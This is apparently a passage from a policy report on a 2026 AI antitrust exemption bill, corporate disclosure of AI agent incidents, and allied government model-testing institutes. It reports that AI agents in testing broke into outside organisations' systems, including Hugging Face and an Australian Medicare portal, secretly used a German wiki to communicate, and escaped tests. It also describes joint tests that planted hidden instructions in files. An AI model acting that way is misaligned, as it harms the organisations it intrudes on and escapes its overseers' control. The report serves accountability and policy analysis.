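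The companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, meaning that only an insubstantial part of the action could serve other ends. If sued, they would have to prove both good faith and this exclusive purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to stop its product or sales teams from using it for something else. These conditions answer part of Ferguson's objection, but they also make the exemption less certain than its supporters suggest. A laboratory that was behind would benefit commercially from nearly any delay, and a plaintiff would say that it agreed to the delay for that reason.

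The provision on delays has bigger weaknesses. Companies would have to give notice but would not need approval, so they could start the delay the same day. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, which protects technical details but might stop customers from learning that an agreement existed. The bill sets no maximum duration, though Felstead had recommended a time limit and a reviewable process. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose or if the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk. Under the second ground, the government would have to show that a delay made AI more dangerous, not just that it harmed customers.

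The bill's list of forbidden conduct is also narrower than its sponsors' summary implies. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. The bill's clause excluding this conduct applies to exchanges of information and assistance, but does not expressly apply to coordinated delays. A price-fixing deal would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. Joint action against suspected copiers is less clear because, to avoid the exclusion for boycotts, the companies might have to present a refusal to serve them as a notified limit on the "use" of AI.

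Latta had offered an earlier version in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. It would also have let either agency seek an injunction if it decided that the companies' conduct was unreasonably anticompetitive. The July version removed the FTC's role and that ground for an injunction, so the government would have less power to stop an agreement that was good for safety but bad for customers.

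The bill has attracted sponsors from both parties but made little progress through Congress. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version, H.R. 9914. The Senate version, S. 5105, was with the Judiciary Committee in late July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. The annual defence bill offered a quicker route because Congress passes one every year. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in that legislation.

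The exemption is in a draft of the defence bill but is not yet law. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on starting debate on the bill, short of the 60 votes required, after Democrats objected to the president's military action against Iran and the level of spending. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that in late November lawmakers still hoped to pass a final version by the end of the year. The antitrust exemption for AI therefore depends partly on the dispute over Iran. If the final bill omits it, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their own bill after the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), but the exemption has always been a bipartisan proposal.

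### Security framing and foreign laboratories

The sponsors presented the July bill as a defence against China. Latta's June amendment was headed "Collaboration on frontier model risks" and listed theft by hostile countries fifth. The July bill listed theft first, named distillation in that item, and referred to "Adversarial Threats" in its title. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) described the bill as a way to combat Chinese espionage. The bill still covered nearly all the other risks, including loss of control over AI and AI that improves itself, so its scope changed much less than its emphasis.

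The Trump administration's behaviour suggests why they did so. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. In September, when Amodei asked for help with a slowdown and warned of rogue AI agents, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". The two requests differ in substance as well as framing, because pooling evidence of distillation doesn't harm customers and a slowdown might harm them considerably. Even so, an American laboratory is more likely to get permission to talk to its competitors if it mentions China.

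The bill's sponsors use security language to argue for removing a legal obstacle to safety cooperation, whereas the companies Abiri describes used it to escape duties at home. The bill would permit sharing but not require it. Despite the security argument, it had not passed by late November.

The bill's antitrust exemption would let an American laboratory exchange warnings with a French one, because the bill borrows the 2015 Act's definition of a "non-Federal entity", which excludes foreign powers but not private foreign companies. But the exemption covers only antitrust law, so the laboratory would still have to classify unpublished details of a jailbreak under the export rules and check the recipient before sending them to the French company. Two American companies could avoid most of this work if only US citizens and permanent residents saw the information. Lawyers would therefore find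 it simplest to approve a channel limited to American companies.

Chinese laboratories are much less likely to join such talks. American companies are unlikely to discuss how to detect copying with the firms they suspect of it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Excluding Moonshot from talks about distillation is reasonable, but if the same channel also carries warnings about jailbreaks, Moonshot, whose models anyone can download, will miss those too. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, complained that Amodei's plan was a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper had an interest in discrediting a proposal that openly aimed to preserve America's lead, but it was right about the order of events, because Amodei wanted democratic countries' laboratories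 to agree on limits before anyone brought in China.

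## Disclosure of the 2026 AI incidents to other companies and governments

In 2026 OpenAI and other AI companies discovered that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Warning the victim reveals no prices or product plans and requires no agreement between competitors, so antitrust law is hardly an obstacle. Yet of OpenAI's three best-known incidents, a victim was the first to disclose one, a news agency another and a prime minister the third.

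### Who told whom, and when

A blank cell marks an unknown date. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Affected party heard from developer | Governments learned | Public learned | Days from incident to developer's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 7–9 |
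| OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a German website | About two months, including June | June, as researchers infer | | By 7 September (European Commission) | Early September, from Reuters | |
| OpenAI agent at the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister | 83 |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | | | | 30 July, from Anthropic | |
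| Meta and Google models in tests run by the contractor Irregular | | | | | | |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, caught the intruders itself. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to find some Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI passed these on, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. Each company had part of the explanation, and they combined the parts within about a day of the alert. They might have done so on 17 July if they had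 compared technical details then, although Hugging Face may not yet have found the server's name.

OpenAI took much longer to report the Medicare breach. The agent had broken into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

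The delay was 83 days in either country's time. News reports usually give it as 84 days, which counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

The Australian government caused some of the later delay. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and first saw the email after almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

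### Explanations for the delays

Most of the delay in reporting the Medicare breach came from late detection. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach only because it began reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack.

Late detection is a weaker excuse for the delay in telling Hugging Face. OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection, but OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents had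 also been using it to communicate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI did promptly report the flaw that the agents had used. It told the developer of the software service on 6 July, a day after its responders found the takeover. Software security has an established routine for reporting flaws to vendors, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting attacks by agents on outsiders.

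That may also explain why OpenAI stayed silent about Medicare for 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted their technical counterparts. OpenAI's choice of mailbox is consistent with his account. But checking facts is a poor reason to withhold a first warning, and OpenAI no longer relies on it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when another agent breached a New South Wales government system in the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours.

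The evidence of deliberate silence concerns DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site that agents used as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes a Reuters report in which unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the site for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but as Nolan reports it, the denial does not address the claim about executives. Legal caution may have played a part, but legal advice does not always delay disclosure. Outside counsel advised OpenAI throughout its response to the Hugging Face attack, and the company still acknowledged its connection to the attack within about a day of discovering it.

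OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. It released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, three weeks after documenting the Medicare breach and a week before reporting it. The timing alone proves little, and no document published so far connects the release to the delay in reporting.

Political risk is easier to see on the Australian side, where the victim also had an interest, for a few days, in keeping the incident quiet. On 18 September an employee in the office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked whether OpenAI would report the breach publicly. The head of information security at Services Australia replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent.

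The three OpenAI cases suggest that a company discloses faster when it expects others to find out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, and OpenAI told it within a day. The Australian government did not know about the Medicare incident, and OpenAI took a month to tell it. DseWiki's moderators had noticed the strange pages and begun deleting them, but OpenAI said nothing publicly until Reuters published its story. Severity could also explain the difference, because the Hugging Face attack was far more serious than the other two, and three cases are too few to separate the explanations. OpenAI did not cite export control or antitrust law as a reason for the Medicare delay, which ordinary corporate failings are enough to explain.

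### What the investigators could publish

On 24 July, after AI executives had publicly demanded details of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a separate 91-page analysis.

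Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's analysis contained more technical evidence. OpenAI also withheld the name of one outside company whose service the agents had used. According to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published its analysis in late July and then corrected parts of it, including which outside parties were involved. Hugging Face's example weakens the case for delaying disclosure until every fact is certain.

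The outside investigators worked within limits that OpenAI set. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the two initially planned, and studied about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, whereas their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. They stated that the published report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

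The restrictions on scope hindered outside scrutiny more than the redactions did. OpenAI excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later attack on its own systems, and how it had conducted its investigation. Outsiders could therefore examine what the agents did in July but could not check who at OpenAI had known about the warning signs, which matters most for explaining the delay. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, repeated a newspaper report that the investigators had received data for only one week. This was close to the truth, because although the period formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

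David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups such as METR depend on the laboratories' goodwill for future access. The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced their judgement while drafting and redacting, but they stood by their conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects intellectual property as a reason to restrict access, because investigators already examine nuclear plants and aircraft whose makers also have trade secrets.

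### Whether other laboratories learned in time

The lessons came too late to prevent most of the 2026 incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's breaches began in April, OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI first announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. By then at least two laboratories had lost control of agents in testing. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is of little use when a laboratory does not understand what its own agents are doing.

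The lesson did not spread well even within OpenAI. The company repaired the software service on 5 and 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The New South Wales breach came more than two months after OpenAI had begun tightening its controls. The company was by then reporting breaches much faster, but it had not stopped them.

After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, public disclosure prompted a competitor to check its own records. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches, which affected three organisations, on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. PBS reported that Meta's agents had also gone wrong in a similar way.

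The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A shared list would have helped in June, when a laboratory that saw one agent misbehave could easily have thought it was an isolated fault.

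### Penalties for disclosure and for silence

OpenAI's admissions led to investigations of the company in two countries. Blumenthal (2026) sent it seven sets of questions on 9 September, asking for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach the same month. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but according to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In Australia, a taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia has reached the press.

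Among other questions, Blumenthal asked why OpenAI released Astra after acknowledging that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. He could ask this because OpenAI had published that finding. A competitor that never ran the test, or never published the result, would not have had to answer. Company lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

The case for a legal duty to disclose incidents rests on how OpenAI acted when disclosure was voluntary. After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of the House, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan it refused to answer. Yet it filed a report on DseWiki with the European Commission, whose rules may have required one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. The evidence is weaker because the Commission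 has not said when the report arrived, and OpenAI may have sent it only after Reuters began asking questions.

Public embarrassment also sped up disclosure without a new law. The time from discovery to notice fell from 29 days for the Medicare breach to at most two for the New South Wales breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon as explaining that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". But embarrassment works only after someone has exposed an earlier failure, and its effect may fade once public attention moves on.

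OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, shows the limits of a voluntary promise. It sets a deadline of six business days for incidents that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Incidents that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the six reports released with the framework did not mention Medicare. Delaying publication while a victim's system remains open to attack makes sense for security, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

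The argument about candour is strongest for detailed analysis, such as a frank account of which employees missed which warnings. Companies will write fewer of these accounts if they may be subpoenaed. A short notice that an agent entered a particular system on a particular date reveals much less, and the victim needs it urgently. A legal duty to send the short notice, with some confidentiality for the later analysis, would reduce candour only slightly. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

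### Reporting duties in force and proposed

Most of the existing and proposed duties send a report to the government that wrote the law.

| Law or bill | Who must receive a report | Deadline | Foreign governments or rival laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty to inform either |
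| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to inform either |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, as Nolan gives them | American companies report to a foreign authority; rivals receive nothing |
| S. 5601, a US Senate bill | The Pentagon, which must then inform the armed services committees of Congress within seven days | 72 hours for an acute national security risk | Neither |

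Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the 2026 incidents. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a break-in at a statistics portal involves none of these.

The European duty is broader, but Article 55 itself only requires a report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the European rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. This is a serious gap because the most capable models often spend months in internal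 testing.

S. 5601 is the clearest example of incident reporting presented as a security measure. Jim Banks, the Republican behind the antitrust bill, introduced it on 29 September with the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. It would cover companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has (The Vanguard USA, 2026). They would have to report espionage, theft, sabotage and similar threats to their models. In the 2026 incidents, however, the models attacked outsiders. The 72-hour clause could cover a rogue agent that endangers national security, but probably not one that reads Australian health statistics.

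The bill would also make a safety duty depend on a commercial relationship that can end for political reasons. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced in May and is fighting in court to keep the company excluded. The bill would not require Anthropic to report anything, however dangerous its models become, as long as the company neither holds nor seeks large defence contracts.

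None of the four sets a deadline for notifying an organisation whose systems an agent has broken into. A Californian official who received a report about Australia's Medicare would have no duty to inform the Australian government, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September does not include Australia. Rival laboratories would have to learn of incidents from the Frontier Model Forum or the press. Australia can close part of the gap through the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027, which could require foreign developers to report directly to its government.

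## Government AI institutes and joint testing among allies

Incident reports reach a government after something has gone wrong. To learn about dangers earlier, the United States, the United Kingdom and several allies have set up institutes that test models, often before release. The American one is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, and the British one is UK AISI. Neither can legally compel a laboratory to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. Nine countries and the European Union compare their methods through an international network founded in 2024.

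### How a government tests a model

The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, as its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A test has up to four steps:

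1. The laboratory gives the institute access. An account for sending prompts is enough for many tests, but a model that refuses a request may still have the dangerous ability. Developers therefore often supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. They have to trust the institute's own security, since a thief who got into such an account would have a more dangerous tool than any customer has.
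2. The institute runs its tests. Public exam questions need no special handling. Questions drawn from weapons research need testers with security clearances and computers approved for secret material. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, and specialists from other agencies give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group concerned with AI and national security.
3. The institute reports to the laboratory, which can then repair the model before launch. The findings describe an unreleased product, so the institute has to keep them confidential. If some are classified, laboratory staff without clearances may learn that their model failed but not how.
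4. Institutes compare methods or results with one another, within the limits of their agreements with the laboratory and their own governments' secrecy rules.

The comparison between institutes is the hardest step to arrange. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could plan an attack on a water company's control system, it could probably send UK AISI an unclassified scoring method easily. It would need the laboratory's consent to send the score. The attack scenario might be classified, and then only British staff with clearances could see it. UK AISI would need the model itself to repeat the test, and for 18 days in June 2026 Anthropic could not have supplied Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence.

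Testers also need more than access to a model to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. It requires at least open-ended querying of the model, adequate computing power and time, and freedom to decide what to test and how to present the results. A government institute can have excellent access to a model without having that freedom.

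### Changes of name and mandate

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". ORF Middle East quotes the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". It would concentrate on outside threats and work with Britain's allies. There is a reasonable argument for removing bias from the institute's work. A technical body that ruled on bias would be drawn into a political dispute and might lose the support of whichever party disliked its rulings.

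In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the AI Safety Institute with CAISI in June 2025. He told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump signed an order in late September telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, so the new wording alone did not change what the centre could test.

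In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The table compares the purposes in the network's *Mission Statement* (2024) with the December announcement and with two later accounts of a list of good testing practices that members agreed on, one from NIST and the other UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

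| Subject | November 2024 | December 2025 and February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members study | "risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems" | "the capabilities of advanced AI"; members have not settled whether evaluations should use models of risk | Narrower |
| Reducing harm | Institutes "suggest solutions" to risks "in order to minimize harm" | No equivalent aim | Dropped |
| Testing | Common best practices, joint tests, sharing of national results | Common best practices | Partly kept |
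| Interpreting and reporting results | Shared approaches to interpreting tests | Detailed advice on objectives, uncertainty, quality checks and plain-language findings | Kept and expanded |
| Inclusion | Help for countries "at all levels of development" to take part | Tests that consider different languages and cultures | Narrower |
| Economic benefits | Responsible innovation and shared benefits | Public trust as a condition for adoption, new jobs and business opportunities | More prominent |
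| Competition between states | No mention | The US aims to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" | Added by the US |

In the December announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the network's old name. This is weak evidence that members stopped caring about safety, since a press release leaves out much that a mission statement would include. The disagreement over risk models, or theories of how the ability a test measures could lead to real harm, is stronger evidence, because members had said plainly in 2024 that they wanted to understand risks. But the disagreement is partly technical, since many useful tests measure general skill and are not tied to a particular harm.

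The British and American governments also describe the same list of practices differently. UK AISI says the list will build trust and support adoption, while NIST presents American participation as a way to promote US interests. Both governments can sign the list because it uses the language of measurement, which may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The members have given up a public commitment to reducing harm, but an institute can still use the list when testing whether a model can write code for cyberattacks.

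### The joint tests

The network's members have published three joint tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. It tested the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its ability in several languages.

The next test, which UK AISI dates to February 2025, checked whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and human reviewers judged the answers, to test how far an automatic judge can replace a person.

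In 2025 the members also tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests on cyberattacks. For fraud and leaks, the institutes assembled 158 tasks in English, half on each subject, and translated them into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They gave the tasks to two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller one with downloadable weights. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to pay a fraudster.

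There were three kinds of task. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to get wrong. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. It passed if it left out that tweet or asked the user what to do.

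The pass rate is the share of tasks that human reviewers marked as passes. It measures more than safety, because refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure. A careless agent and an overcautious one could therefore get the same score, though reviewers also recorded the kind of failure. Two other models also judged the agents' behaviour, and the institutes calculated how often each disagreed with the human reviewers. One of these models officially supported only English, so using it was a demanding test of whether a cheap automatic judge can work in Telugu.

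Seah and colleagues explain that the models' results were secondary because methods for testing agents were still new. The findings were mostly about how to test, and members applied them. After the language test, they added a second automatic judge, translated the judges' instructions, and asked human reviewers to record more about the quality of each answer. They also found translating software tools harder than translating prompts, because they had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would really write in the local language.

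The United States does not appear among the participants in the language test or the agent test. Its institute was in some disorder at the time. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left after Trump's first executive order on AI, and Lutnick then rewrote the institute's mandate. This disorder is at least as likely to explain the absence as any security objection to working with allies.

The members that took part also contributed unequally. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and translated and reviewed material in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models. Singapore ran the main fraud and leak tests, and France and South Korea tried variations. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*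 (2025), but Adan and colleagues class it as running tests that others had designed. If a leading member withdraws, the remaining institutes may be unable to repeat a test they contributed to without that member's computers, access or expertise.

The network ran all three tests before it changed its name, and Adan and colleagues still counted only three in November 2026. Its other work has continued. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and in 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make scores comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep usable logs. It builds on a NIST publication, so the United States has influenced the network's methods despite missing two of its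 tests. Members plan to work on agents next.

The Canadian institute has also suggested how testers can publish without helping attackers. It argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold jailbreak details and data on weapons and cyberattacks. This would work well for most of what the network does, but two institutes that need the withheld details to check each other's results would still need a confidential channel.

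### Security agencies and publication in Washington

Security agencies can improve government tests. Testers need to judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen or a weapon is correct, and many of the people qualified to do so hold clearances and work in government. Intelligence agencies also know more than civilian testers about what hostile states can already do, so they can better judge whether a model would help those states. This work requires some secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified test keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect.

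She objects to how much else is secret under the order of 2 June. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency design the test, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for the scheme to cover. The order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Outside researchers cannot check whether officials apply the same threshold to every company, and a developer's own engineers may not know the threshold if they lack clearances.

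About a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Officials also reportedly told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI continued testing for the government. It was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

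National security is only part of the explanation. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The British experience also suggests that a security mandate need not stop publication. CAISI stopped publishing when security officials gained influence over it, but UK AISI has kept publishing tools and guidance since renaming itself the AI Security Institute in 2025.

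The halt made it harder to judge the June export order, because the public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. Other organisations still publish some joint work. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre that involve knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they identified a question as risky. Scale published the scores but kept the questions secret so that developers could not train models on them. This is close to what the Canadian institute recommends.

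CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over, and some officials thought this was because of the White House's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings that embarrassed technology companies, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring the centre more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

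OpenAI wants the government to strengthen CAISI. It has an interest in this, since it would naturally prefer a civilian tester it already knows to security agencies that might delay its products. The House science committee has also approved a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect publication only if it required the centre to publish.

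Laboratories and allies also have little information about the voluntary scheme. The White House met its deadline for a testing framework, but by early August it had not said publicly what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House declined to release key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

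### European access to American models

The EU AI Office belongs to the network but is part of a regulator, the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the Union, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to three per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

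The AI Office's legal powers also give laboratories a reason to avoid showing it anything early. After a bad test result, UK AISI can tell the developer and perhaps publish a report, whereas the AI Office could use the result as evidence for a fine. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a laboratory to give the office only what the law requires, so the office might see a dangerous model later than an institute with no legal powers would. However, a developer that dislikes the AI Office's findings cannot simply end the relationship, as it can with a voluntary tester. The joint cyber tests of 2025 do not show how willing laboratories are to share models before release, because the members designed the tests to improve methods, which does not require an unreleased model.

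Voluntary testing in the United States is also less separate from regulation than it appears. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users. A laboratory that shows CAISI a dangerous capability is therefore revealing it to a department that claims the power to bar all foreigners from using the model.

The June order applied to testers in Brussels as well as London, before the AI Office could enforce demands for access. If Commerce issued a similar order now, a laboratory could face a European demand to open its model for inspection and an American ban on doing so. Switching the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did, would comply with the American order but deny the European testers the access they had demanded.

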